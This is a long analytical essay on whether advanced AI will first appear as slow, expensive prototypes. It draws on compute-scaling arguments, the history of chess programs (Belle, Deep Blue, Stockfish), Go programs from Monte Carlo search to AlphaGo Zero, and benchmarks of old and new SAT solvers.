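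Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in the comments that a weaker version of the new method would come first, and that people could combine it with language models to make it useful sooner. He expected the method to work first at enormous scale. He thought that at least a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a much bigger cluster of computers to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research.

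Greenblatt suggested that an early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as the brain. If it also needed 1,000 times as much as Byrnes's finished algorithm, training it would take about 2 × 10^25 operations, the same as GPT-4. Several companies could easily afford this, so the disagreement is largely about whether any of them would think the method worth trying at that scale. Greenblatt's forecast depends on somebody seeing the method's promise while it is still inefficient, but Byrnes expects almost everybody to ignore it at that stage.

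Another commenter defended the idea of a gradual approach by pointing out that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful by itself. If the brain depends on 20 separate innovations, a system with only some of them might be a human-level AI that is very expensive to run. Someone else objected that engineers who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece, even though its inventors improved it gradually. This objection is fair if researchers are copying the brain, but weaker if they are designing their own algorithm and testing it as they go.

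Byrnes and Greenblatt also argued from Go. Byrnes compared his algorithm to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human was hard, but getting it far beyond that took little extra work. Greenblatt agreed that one training run of the related AlphaGo Zero climbed from an Elo rating of about 2400 to 4000 between its 15th and 40th hours, less than a threefold increase in compute. But he thought that single runs exaggerate the speed, and that going from skilled to strongly superhuman probably takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. He also pointed out that older Go programs were already fairly good before the new method beat the best humans using vast compute. By analogy, language models would automate a lot of human work before Byrnes's algorithm arrived, and the algorithm would need a big cluster.

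### Expensive to train, cheap to run

Even if Greenblatt is right about the cluster, the first competent system may not be slow. A learned system can be very expensive to train and still do each task quickly and cheaply.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on about 300 billion tokens of text. The model has 175 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running the trained model takes about two.

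- Training: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10^23 operations.
- Writing a 1,000-token answer: 2 × 175 billion × 1,000 = 3.5 × 10^14 operations.

The training run therefore used as much compute as generating 900 million answers. One person talking at an ordinary speed, about 130 words a minute, would need about 43,000 working years to say that much text. A developer with enough compute to train such a model once has enough to run a great many copies of it as soon as training ends.

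A version of GPT-3 trained with less compute would have written worse text, probably faster, rather than the same text slowly. Under the scaling rule that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, the best way to use 100 times as much training compute is to make the model about 10 times larger and train it on 10 times as much text. A model with a hundredth of the training compute therefore has about a tenth of the parameters, and takes a tenth as much compute to produce each token. So early versions of a learned system are normally weak rather than slow. If the system's output is useless until training compute reaches some level, the first useful version may already be cheap to run, and people who watched only for slow successes would have seen no sign of it beforehand.

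### Paying at inference for a smaller training run

Developers can bring back the slow stage by giving a less well trained model more compute for each task, for example by letting it reason longer or make several attempts. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reports a rule of thumb from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) that each technique of this kind cuts either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten, but increases the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* similarly estimates that ten times the inference compute is often worth three to ten times the pre-training compute (the compute for the main stage of training).

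MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives an example from GPQA-diamond, a test of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models in the higher band of training compute needed 111,300 tokens, and models with a tenth as much training compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller, because smaller models use less compute per token. If the models with less training compute had about a third of the parameters, as the 2022 scaling rule would imply, they used four or five times as much inference compute.

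An expensive version of a capability can be available considerably earlier than a cheaper one. Suppose a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, and a model can match one trained with ten times as much compute by using more compute per use. The developer can then afford the smaller training run 20 months before the larger one. If better methods also cut the training compute needed for a given result sixfold a year, the lead shrinks to about nine months. During that time, each use of the capability costs perhaps 10 to 100 times as much as it will later.

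Villalobos and Atkinson thought the slow stage could be much longer for tasks where a *verifier* can check whether an answer is correct, using little compute and without being given the correct answer. A computer can test a program or check a formal proof, so a developer can let the model keep trying until an attempt passes. They estimated that up to a million times the usual inference compute could be useful for such tasks. Without a verifier, a correct answer among a million attempts is of little use because nobody knows which one it is.

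According to Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many*, the trade between training and inference compute often holds over only a few orders of magnitude before returns diminish. GPT-3 could not have matched a model with a million times its training compute by writing for longer.

Developers also have commercial reasons to start with the expensive version. A company that wants a result quickly can train a larger model on relatively little text, then later use more training compute on a smaller model that does the same work more cheaply. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* suggests that heavier use of inference compute may raise the cost of the first human-level systems and reduce how many copies a developer can run at once. That would make Christiano's expensive early stage more likely even for learned systems.

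There is some evidence that increasing inference compute also improves performance faster than increasing reinforcement learning. Epoch AI discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's observation about OpenAI's results on AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The Epoch article treats this comparison cautiously because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis and the graphs had few points.

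### Evidence that would settle it

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a bet about Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had recently released. Christiano expected its value to start low, perhaps below $10 million a year, and double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. They never settled the terms, partly because income depends on competition and adoption as well as what the model can do. For several years after that, coding assistants were useful for only part of a programmer's job, roughly as Christiano predicted. This counts only a little against Yudkowsky, because his claim was mainly about self-improving AI.

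In a follow-up discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano asked whether the arrival of neural networks would show up as a noticeable jump on a graph of chess programs' strength over time. A graph of the compute needed to reach a fixed strength would be more useful for the question of slow prototypes. The compute needed would start high and fall if a capability went through a slow stage, but would start near the level people could already afford if the capability appeared suddenly.

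Evaluators could run a similar test on language models by collecting tasks that a new model does with little compute, then giving them to its predecessor with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the usual inference compute. If the predecessor managed nearly all of them, anyone watching its high-compute runs would have had warning of what the new model could do. If it failed a task at every amount of compute, the test would have found no slow stage for that task. Forecasters would need to know how common such tasks are, and whether they include the capabilities that people most want warning about.

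This test would not settle the argument between Byrnes and Greenblatt, because Byrnes expects the dangerous system to come from a different kind of algorithm. The best evidence would be the first such algorithm to do valuable intellectual work that language models could not. It would support Greenblatt if it needed a cluster the size of GPT-4's, and Byrnes if it needed ten chips. But Byrnes expects superintelligence to follow within two years, and perhaps within a week.

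## Forecasts made from slow chess and Go programs

Chess programmers were measuring how much extra compute improved their programs long before any program could beat the best humans. Some of them published forecasts based on those measurements, and in 1997 the world champion lost to one of the machines whose performance they had forecast. Go programmers had almost nothing to measure until 2006. In 2014, well-informed people thought computers would need another decade to beat the best Go players, but it took less than two years.

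### What a chess program does with more compute

A chess program chooses its move by generating every legal move in the current position, then every reply, and so on up to some limit. Chess programmers call one move by one player a *ply*. The program scores each position at the limit with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up the pieces on each side and adjusts for things like an exposed king. It then works backwards from those scores to find its best move, just as an exhaustive search would work backwards from the results of finished games.

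A typical position has about 38 legal moves, so each extra ply means examining about 38 times as many positions. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that alpha-beta pruning reduces this factor to six. Suppose the program has found a safe move and is now considering one that leaves its queen undefended. Once it sees that the opponent can take the queen for nothing, it can reject the move without examining any other replies. Pruning doesn't change which move the program chooses. The factor falls to roughly the square root of 38 because, at best, the program needs to examine only one reply instead of 38 at every other ply. With pruning, a computer 1,000 times as fast can look almost four plies further ahead, compared with two without it.

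Programs also follow captures past the limit until the position settles. Otherwise a program might stop just after its queen takes a pawn and miss that the opponent can take the queen. Hsu (1999) cites an early measurement in which this extra step improved play as much as searching four plies deeper. The extra step made the program examine two to four times as many positions, whereas four more plies would have meant up to 1,000 times as many. So even in chess, where compute mattered a great deal, one good idea could improve play as much as a few hundred times more compute.

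### Belle plays itself

By the late 1970s, programmers knew that faster hardware improved chess programs. Chess 4.5 played more than 200 Elo points better on a supercomputer than on its usual machine, which was a tenth as fast. Ken Thompson, who had built the chess machine Belle with Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories, wanted to know how long such gains would continue. Belle had special circuits for chess, looked about eight plies ahead, and became the first machine to play at US master level.

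Thompson had Belle play matches against itself, with one side searching a ply deeper than the other. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists the results. In the first experiment, at depths of three to eight plies, each extra ply added 246 Elo points on average. In the second, which Thompson ran with Condon at depths of up to nine plies, it added 217. Since an extra ply requires about a sixfold increase in speed, or about 2.6 doublings, each doubling added roughly 85 to 95 points.

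The second experiment also seemed to show the gains shrinking. Regan says in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that returns diminished beyond seven plies. Heinz thinks the experiment was too small to show this, because each match had only 20 games. If the deeper side scores 75% over 20 games, the 95% range for its real advantage runs from about 40 to 480 Elo points. Heinz estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

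Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, who designed faster machines, had another reason to doubt the decline. In *Deep Blue System Overview* (1995), they reported that two later machines, Hitech and Deep Thought, played well above the level that Belle's curve predicted for their speed. They weren't sure why, but suggested that deeper search might need different chess knowledge, or that Belle's designers had not optimised it for higher speeds.

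Heinz eventually found a clear decline in the gain from searching one ply deeper, using matches of 1,050 to 3,000 games with the commercial program Fritz 6. Going from six plies to seven added 169 rating points, but going from eleven to twelve added only 84. The deeper side lost about one game in nine throughout, but it won fewer games and drew more as depth increased, with draws rising from 30% of games to 52%.

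Draws also limit how high a chess rating can go. Regan points out that if a program can draw some share of its games against any opponent, even a perfect player's rating can exceed the program's by only a limited amount. For example, if the program can always draw one game in five, its opponent scores at most 90%, a lead of about 380 Elo points. A straight line on a graph of Elo against compute must therefore bend eventually, although nobody in 1982 could have said where. Guid and Bratko found that how much returns diminish depends partly on the quality of the evaluation function.

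In the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005), Thompson recalled a rough calculation from the early 1980s that a machine would be world class at 12 or 13 plies. Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second, and searching four plies deeper would take 6^4, or about 1,300, times as many, which is roughly 200 million. If speed doubled every 18 months from 1982, the waiting-time formula gives a date of about 1998. Doubling every year would give 1992, and every two years would give 2003.

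### Two forecasts in 1990

By 1990 two groups at Carnegie Mellon University had much stronger machines. Hans Berliner's group built Hitech, which passed a rating of 2400 in 1988. Feng-hsiung Hsu and some fellow graduate students built Deep Thought, which beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen the same year and reached 2552.

Berliner's group ran its own self-play experiment, with 1,056 games between versions of Hitech and of Lotech, the same program with some of its chess knowledge removed. Each extra ply added 195 points to Hitech's rating and 232 to Lotech's, similar to the gains for Belle. The group nevertheless warned that such projections had repeatedly been too high. They thought a few more plies could not make up for a large enough gap in knowledge, and concluded that deeper search alone "will not in any foreseeable time lead to World Championship level chess".

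Hsu's group drew the opposite conclusion from a similar slope:

1. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second and played at about 2600.
2. A new machine with 1,000 custom chips would examine about a billion positions a second, or 1,333 times as many.
3. At six times the work per ply, that would let it look four plies further, to a depth of 14 or 15.
4. At 200 points per ply, it would gain 800 points and reach 3400, which was 500 above Kasparov's record.

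Hsu and colleagues thought that speed alone would make the machine a serious challenger, and that with other planned improvements it would win, "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov told them that such a machine might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" Compute! (1990) reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery also predicted a computer would be world champion within four years.

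Murray Campbell co-wrote both the Berliner paper and the Hsu paper. Their conclusions differ partly because Berliner's group asked what more depth would do if knowledge stayed the same, while Hsu's group planned to add knowledge as well. But the groups also disagreed about whether each extra ply would keep adding 200 points for another four plies.

### What Deep Blue settled

IBM hired Hsu, Campbell and Thomas Anantharaman, and the project became Deep Blue. The machine lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997. The speed and depth in the table come from *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001). Regan estimated the rating by comparing each of Deep Blue's moves with a much later program's evaluations.

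| | Hsu's forecast in 1990 | Deep Blue in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions examined per second | About 1 billion | 126 million |
| Depth to which it examined every line | 14 or 15 plies | 12.2 plies |
| Elo rating | 3400 | 2850 ± 190 |
| Date | Perhaps 1992 | 1997 |

The match result gives nearly the same rating. Scoring 3½ out of 6 against Kasparov, who was rated about 2815, is a performance of about 2875, though Hsu warned against taking a rating from six games too seriously. Regan's method puts the 1996 machine, which lost, at 2915, slightly above the one that won. His error ranges are too wide to show which version was better, but they rule out a rating of 3400.

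The forecast was 550 points too high. About 100 of those points come from a difference in scale, since the article put Kasparov's record at about 2900 when his international rating was 2800. Another 230 come from speed. Deep Blue was 168 times as fast as Deep Thought rather than 1,333 times, which at 200 points per ply should have added about 570 points instead of 800. The remaining 220 come from the 200-point rule. Deep Blue gained only about 120 points per ply over Deep Thought, even though its designers had also added chess knowledge. Regan's error range for that gain is about 55 to 190 points per ply.

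The speed fell short for ordinary engineering reasons. Hsu had designed Deep Thought's chip in six months, but the new one took more than three years because it had its own search controller and a large evaluation function. IBM used 480 chips, which could examine about a billion positions a second if all were busy, but dividing the work among them left them idle much of the time. Campbell and colleagues estimated that the full machine was about 8% efficient in sharp positions and 12% in quiet ones.

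Berliner's group was right that speed would not be enough in practice. The 1996 match was level after four games, but Kasparov then worked out Deep Blue's weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu's slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, make the same point about Deep Thought, which could play like a grandmaster in tournaments but not in a match against someone who had studied it. The Deep Blue team decided that its search was good enough and spent most of the year after the match on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000.

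In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata credited most of the improvement to knowledge, because doubling the speed had added only a fraction of a ply. Simon had earlier predicted a computer champion by 1967. Their argument is plausible, but a fraction of a ply was not negligible. The two match scores differ by about 180 Elo points. By Simon and Munakata's figures, doubling the speed adds about half a ply, which is worth about 90 points at Belle's rate or 55 at Deep Blue's. So speed might explain a third to a half of the difference, although two six-game matches are too few to be sure the program had improved at all.

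It is also hard to separate compute from knowledge, because more compute lets a program use more knowledge. In ordinary software, a more elaborate evaluation function slows the search and may make the program play worse overall. Deep Blue's chips took a fixed time to evaluate a position, however many of their features the designers used. The same evaluation could take up to 40,000 instructions on a general-purpose computer. *Computer Chess and Search* describes a similar effect in Cray Blitz, which could search every line and still keep much of its slow-to-compute chess knowledge once it ran on a faster computer.

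Regan concludes that Deep Blue fell between the two forecasts. It is unclear whether Berliner's group was strictly wrong, because Deep Blue did have more chess knowledge. But anyone who took their paper to mean that no computer would beat the world champion for decades was proved wrong within seven years.

The two less ambitious forecasts did better. Thompson's forecast of 12 or 13 plies matches Deep Blue's 12.2. In 1995 Hsu, Campbell and Hoane calculated the speed needed to play level with Kasparov. They added 200 points to Deep Thought's 350-point deficit because Kasparov would study the machine's games. Making up those 550 points would take about three more plies, which meant 216 times Deep Thought's speed and at least 150 million positions a second. Deep Blue won narrowly at 126 million. Both calculations estimated how much compute would be enough for a fixed target, and neither depended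 on the slope continuing far above the best human.

Deep Thought lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, an international master, with days for each move. The loss counts against treating Deep Thought as a champion that merely needed more time, though Valvo had the extra time as well, which complicates the "superhuman but slow" argument. Campbell and colleagues saw that Valvo had looked much further ahead than the machine in the lines that mattered, and the loss persuaded the team to make Deep Blue search important lines far more deeply than others.

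### Why this did not work for Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A position has around 250 legal moves, so each extra ply of search takes about 16 times as much work, even with ideal alpha-beta pruning. At Deep Blue's speed, a program could have searched between eight and nine plies deep in three minutes.

An eight-ply search had been enough to make Belle a chess master, but Go programmers had no good evaluation function to apply at the end of the search. A chess player who is a queen ahead is usually winning, but a Go player with more stones on the board may be losing badly. A large group of stones can be doomed long before anyone captures it, and whether it survives may depend on a fight dozens of moves later.

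Go programs therefore relied on patterns and rules that programmers wrote by hand. In Go, the weaker player can place extra stones first as a handicap, normally nine at most. In 1998 Martin Müller, a Go programmer and strong amateur, gave 29 stones to Many Faces of Go, one of the best programs of the time, and still won. Like the mechanical dictionary, such a program lacked knowledge rather than speed, so forecasters had no slowdown factor to use. In 1999 Hsu was optimistic about Japanese chess but thought Go might remain well beyond computers in the near future.

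### Monte Carlo tree search

The physicist Bernd Brügmann had already found a way around the evaluation problem in 1993. His program Gobble played thousands of games to the end with mostly random moves, because a finished game of Go is easier to score than an unfinished position is to judge. It then favored moves that had appeared in more successful games. Gobble contained little Go knowledge beyond the rules, and on a small 9 by 9 board it played at about 25 kyu, the level of a beginner.

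Faster computers would have made Gobble's averages more precise, but they were averages of the wrong thing. A terrible move with only one good answer wins most random games, because a random opponent seldom finds the answer. In 2006 Rémi Coulom solved this by combining random games with a growing tree of moves, in a program called Crazy Stone. The method, *Monte Carlo tree search*, repeats four steps:

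1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in its tree, favouring those that have done well or that it has seldom tried.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. It plays the rest of the game from there with random or nearly random moves.
4. It records the winner at every position it passed through on the way down.

When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

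In the same year Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a widely used rule for the first step. A move that has won *w* of its *n* simulated games scores *w*/*n* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*), where *N* is the total number of games simulated from that position and *c* controls how much the program explores. Suppose move A has won 60 of 100 games and move B has won 10 of 20. With *c* = 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and B scores 0.50 + 0.49 = 0.99. The program tries B next because it has simulated few games with B.

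This also deals with the terrible move. Once the program has tried the opponent's one good answer a few times and found that it wins, it plays more and more games down that line, so the move's average falls. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that with unlimited time the method settles on the best move. It also played better the longer it ran, which mattered more for forecasting because Go programmers could now extrapolate how well it would play with more computing time.

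### Adding processors to MoGo

A French group soon applied this idea on large machines with its program MoGo. In August 2008, MoGo ran on 800 processors of a Dutch supercomputer and beat Kim Myungwan, a professional player, with a nine-stone handicap in its favor. In February 2009 it beat another professional, Zhou Junxun, with seven stones. Both wins took a lot of computing power and still fell well short of the target, so a forecaster needed to know how much additional processors would improve MoGo's play.

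In 2010, Amine Bourki, Olivier Teytaud and colleagues published results from playing a Go program against a copy of itself that ran twice as many simulated games per move. On the full board, the copy won about 90% of the time when the original ran 1,000 simulations, a lead of about 380 Elo points. When the original ran 256,000, the copy won less than 60% of the time, a lead of about 60 points.

Richard Segal of IBM studied the program Fuego in the same year and also found a limit to what more search could achieve. He found that up to 64 processor threads could share one search almost perfectly if each thread temporarily counted the line it was exploring as a loss, which kept the others from following it. Otherwise, adding threads stopped helping at about eight. Segal also mentioned that Zen, running on a single four-core machine, had defeated MoGo at the 2009 Computer Olympiad because it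 was the better program, even though MoGo had 160 times as many cores.

Progress against professionals slowed as well. Zen beat Takemiya Masaki with a four-stone handicap in 2012, and two years later Crazy Stone still needed four stones to beat Yoda Norimoto. In May 2014 Wired magazine asked Coulom when a program would win without a handicap. He said maybe ten years, but that he didn't like making predictions. In *Superintelligence*, published that year, Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if this continued.

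### AlphaGo

In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1.

AlphaGo still used Monte Carlo tree search, but guided it with two neural networks. The *policy network* suggested promising moves, so the search could ignore most of the 250 possibilities. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using 30 million positions from games on an online server. The *value network* estimated who would win from a given position. This was the evaluation function that Go programmers had never managed to write by hand.

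David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind measured what each part of AlphaGo contributed by removing parts and playing the resulting programs against one another at five seconds a move. Fan Hui was rated 2908 on their scale.

| Program | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPU cores | 1929 |
| AlphaGo's search without neural networks | 48 CPUs | 1457 |
| AlphaGo's policy network without search | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 1517 |
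| Complete AlphaGo on one machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2890 |
| Complete AlphaGo on many machines | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3140 |

Adding the neural networks to AlphaGo's search gained more than 1,400 Elo points on one machine. Running AlphaGo on about 22 times as many GPUs and 25 times as many CPUs gained another 250, or about 56 per doubling of GPUs. AlphaGo was already as strong as the professional Fan Hui on one machine, so DeepMind did not need the large cluster to reach professional strength.

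Compute still mattered. With one GPU instead of eight, the single-machine version's rating dropped to 2181, because the networks could evaluate far fewer positions in five seconds. DeepMind had also used 50 GPUs for about a month to train the networks. The credit can't be divided neatly between search and learning, since each reached a rating of only about 1500 alone but they reached 2890 together.

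The ten-year forecasts look reasonable if they were about the programs of 2014, which another program later overtook. Crazy Stone was about 980 points below Fan Hui. If each doubling of compute added 60 points, as in the largest test by Bourki and colleagues, Crazy Stone needed 16 doublings to catch up. At one doubling a year, faster hardware would have taken until about 2031, and longer to match Lee Sedol, who was considerably stronger than Fan Hui.

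Forecasters could have seen the replacement coming, but only barely. In December 2014, Chris Maddison and colleagues, several of whom later worked on AlphaGo, described a network that chose its moves without looking ahead. It beat the older program GNU Go in 97% of games and roughly matched a good Monte Carlo program that simulated about a million positions per move. Like most early versions of learned systems, the network was weak rather than slow.

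### Using slow search to train a fast network

AlphaGo's value network replaced a slow calculation with a fast one. Without it, DeepMind could judge a position accurately by having its policy network play out the rest of the game many times and counting the wins. Instead, the researchers collected 30 million positions from different games that the policy network had played against itself, and trained the value network to predict who had won. A single evaluation by the trained network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games, and took about 15,000 times less computation.

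AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, applied the same idea to choosing moves. It learned without any human games, starting from random play, and used a single network that gave both a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Training repeated these steps:

1. The network suggests moves for the current position.
2. A tree search explores 1,600 continuations, using the network's suggestions to decide where to look and its estimates to judge the results.
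3. The program plays a move that the search tried often, and continues against itself until the game ends.
4. The training procedure adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's choices, and its estimates towards the actual result.
5. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which are therefore stronger.

Suppose the network gives a move a 10% probability, but the search spends 900 of its 1,600 simulations on it. Training then raises the network's probability for that move towards 56%, its share of the simulations. Next time, the network will rate the move highly before any search, so the search can start from there and look for a better one.

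The final network had a rating of 3055 when it chose moves without any search. That was above Fan Hui and within 100 points of the version of AlphaGo that had beaten him with 176 GPUs. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5185 on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for running neural networks. The version that beat Lee Sedol had used 48 TPUs and reached 3739. Learning had made the new program much stronger before any search, but search still added more than 2,100 points.

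Most of the compute had gone into training. AlphaGo Zero's longest run included about 29 million games. At roughly 200 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, that is around 9 trillion network evaluations. The network could play 46 billion games without search using the same number of evaluations.

A forecast based on a program's slowdown factor can therefore greatly overestimate the wait. If the slow program produces good answers, developers can run it many times in advance and train a fast program to imitate those answers. In 2014 Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues did this with Atari video games. Their tree search scored well but was far too slow to play in real time, so they trained a faster network on its games. The network played in real time and outscored the best earlier real-time program.

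Go and Atari were unusually good subjects for this. A computer can simulate them exactly with little computation, and their rules determine the winner or score. Each training example for a bin-picking robot might require an hour of computing and then an attempt to pick up a real part.

Chess later went through the same change. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind had Stockfish, a leading chess program, search positions from 10 million human games and score the possible moves. They trained a network on about 15 billion of these scores. Without looking ahead, the network reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast online games. It was clearly weaker than the searches it had learned from, and it sometimes failed to finish off a won game because it did not plan across moves.

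## Old programs on new hardware and new programs on old hardware

Chess and Go programmers improved their software while computers got faster, so their programs' match results can't show what faster computers would have done alone. But many old programs survive, and people can run them on later machines. They can also run later programs on old machines, or limit a new machine to the amount of calculation an old one could do.

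Running an old program on a new machine directly tests whether a slow prototype only needed more compute, because it shows how well the program performs when nothing but the hardware has changed. The reverse test, running a new program on an old machine, shows whether there was a hardware overhang.

### Kasparov's level on a home computer

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, tested how little compute Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, needs to play at Kasparov's level. Stockfish played thousands of games against older programs and slower versions of itself. Hippke slowed it by limiting how many positions it could examine, and converted those limits into processor speeds. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486, a home computer processor from 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS, whereas Deep Blue needed 480 special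 chips three years later. Hippke estimated that the overhang was slightly more than ten years at its widest, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

The exact date is uncertain. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke used Stockfish's measured speed on old processors instead of their MIPS ratings, which moved the date to 1997. That may be too late. By the ratings and speeds in the same article, Stockfish needs to examine about 83,000 positions a move to reach a rating of 2850. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 could do that in 13 seconds, well within the three minutes or so that tournament players have for each move.

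Nobody has settled the date by playing such a machine against grandmasters. In a 2020 chess forum thread, *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?*, one participant guessed that Stockfish 11 could beat the world champion Magnus Carlsen on that Pentium. Another doubted that ratings from games between programs apply to games against people. Even if the 1997 date is right, an ordinary PC could have matched Kasparov in the same year Deep Blue did.

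Hippke's second test also gives a scaling curve. In each row of this table, Stockfish examines about eight times as many positions as in the row above.

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1903 | |
| 34,100 | 2716 | 813 |
| 273,100 | 3030 | 314 |
| 2.2 million | 3240 | 210 |
| 17.5 million | 3302 | 62 |

The four steps added 1,399 points in total, while a forecaster who extrapolated linearly from the first step alone would have expected about 3,250. How soon the gains shrink depends on the program. In a similar test, the older program Houdini 3 still gained 79 points from a doubling to about 4 million positions a move, compared with 28 for Stockfish.

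### What faster machines did for old chess programs

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) reports matches between Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the new one. Good home processors became about eight times as fast over those eight years. Eight times as much compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points, half of the 379 that separated the two versions on a rating list. At the rate processors were improving, hardware alone would have taken a little over 13 years to supply the 32-fold increase.

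Hippke concluded that compute explains 30% to 50% of progress in chess over the period, but this uses the wrong total. The 379-point gap is between the two programs with the same compute, so it leaves out the 189 points gained from hardware. The full gain, from the old program on the old machine to the new program on the new one, is about 570 points, and hardware accounts for a third of it. Hippke's lower figure uses a gap of 631 points from games between Stockfish versions, which exaggerate differences. Adding the hardware gain to that gap puts the hardware share at less than a quarter. All the games were also very fast, at 30 seconds or less.

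Hippke also tested a longer wait by running Rebel 6, a strong program from the mid-1990s, against Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. Elo can't measure the difference in strength from that result, because its formula gives a score of zero only when the difference is infinite.

Hippke later rented a faster server and played 1,911 more games, in which Rebel drew 18 and won none. That put Rebel about 940 points behind Stockfish, with a rating of roughly 2690. Its rating on a 90 MHz Pentium had been 2415, so Hippke attributed about 275 points to hardware, or 23% of the difference between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the modern machine. A forum thread called *Hardware vs Software* quotes a similar rating, 2642, for the 1990s program Fritz 5.32 in tests from 2005 to 2009, though Hippke believed those tests had used an old processor.

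The 23% is probably too low. Rebel's Pentium rating came from games with about three minutes a move, but the new games allowed only about two seconds. Although the new processor was some 200 times as fast, Rebel could therefore do only two or three times as much calculation per move. With three minutes a move on the new server, it would have had 86 times as long. If each doubling added 30 points, which is at the low end of what chess enthusiasts report, Rebel would have reached a rating of about 2880.

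That is slightly above Kasparov's rating, so the rerun makes Erdil's claim about "superhuman but slow" home chess programs plausible. However, nobody has played the longer games, and the ratings come from matches between programs.

Rebel would still have been a poor guide to how much compute strong chess requires. Hippke found that Rebel matched Stockfish 13 when given 800 times as much time per move (21 seconds against 0.026). If compute doubles every year, a forecaster who assumed that future programs would be as inefficient as Rebel would predict that level of play almost ten years too late.

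Hardware accounted for more of the improvement in an earlier test, which Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, published in a 2010 chess forum post, *Final results*. He ran the 1995 and 2010 versions of Crafty on the same machine, and the newer one was 360 points stronger. He then halved the old version's thinking time twice, which lowered its rating by 76 points and then by another 88. Hyatt estimated that computers had become about 1,000 times as fast since 1995, or ten doublings. At 80 points per doubling, faster hardware had added 800 points, about twice as many as better software.

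Hyatt measured only two of the ten doublings and assumed that the others were worth about the same. Another forum member objected that one program's progress is not the same as progress in chess. Crafty was competitive with the best programs in the mid-1990s, but by 2010 Hyatt thought it was 200 to 300 points behind. Adding that gap brings the software gain to around 600 points.

*Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) describes a match Silver arranged after hearing a grandmaster say that chess programs had improved over the past decade only because computers were faster. Komodo 8, a new program, ran on a smartphone and played Deep Shredder 10, a 2006 program running on a desktop computer about 50 times as fast. Komodo won 5–1. Six games are too few for a precise rating, and one reader doubted that a 2006 program could use a 2014 processor efficiently, but the result is hard to reconcile with the grandmaster's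 claim.

Much of Komodo's advantage came from ignoring more bad moves. According to *Some fun with Komodo 8*, another forum thread, Komodo examined about 64,000 positions on average to search ten plies deep, while Shredder 6, from 2002, examined 2.3 million. Shredder also spent about twice as long on each position, so it needed roughly 80 times as much computing time to play as well.

### Twenty years of SAT solvers

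Researchers have made the same swap with SAT solvers. A SAT solver takes a logical formula with true-or-false variables and either finds values that make the formula true or shows that there are none. Engineers use SAT solvers for jobs such as checking chip designs. As with delivery routes, the worst cases are extremely hard, but *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) describes how useful SAT has become for solving practical problems efficiently.

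Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new solvers on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. They gave each solver up to 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
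| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

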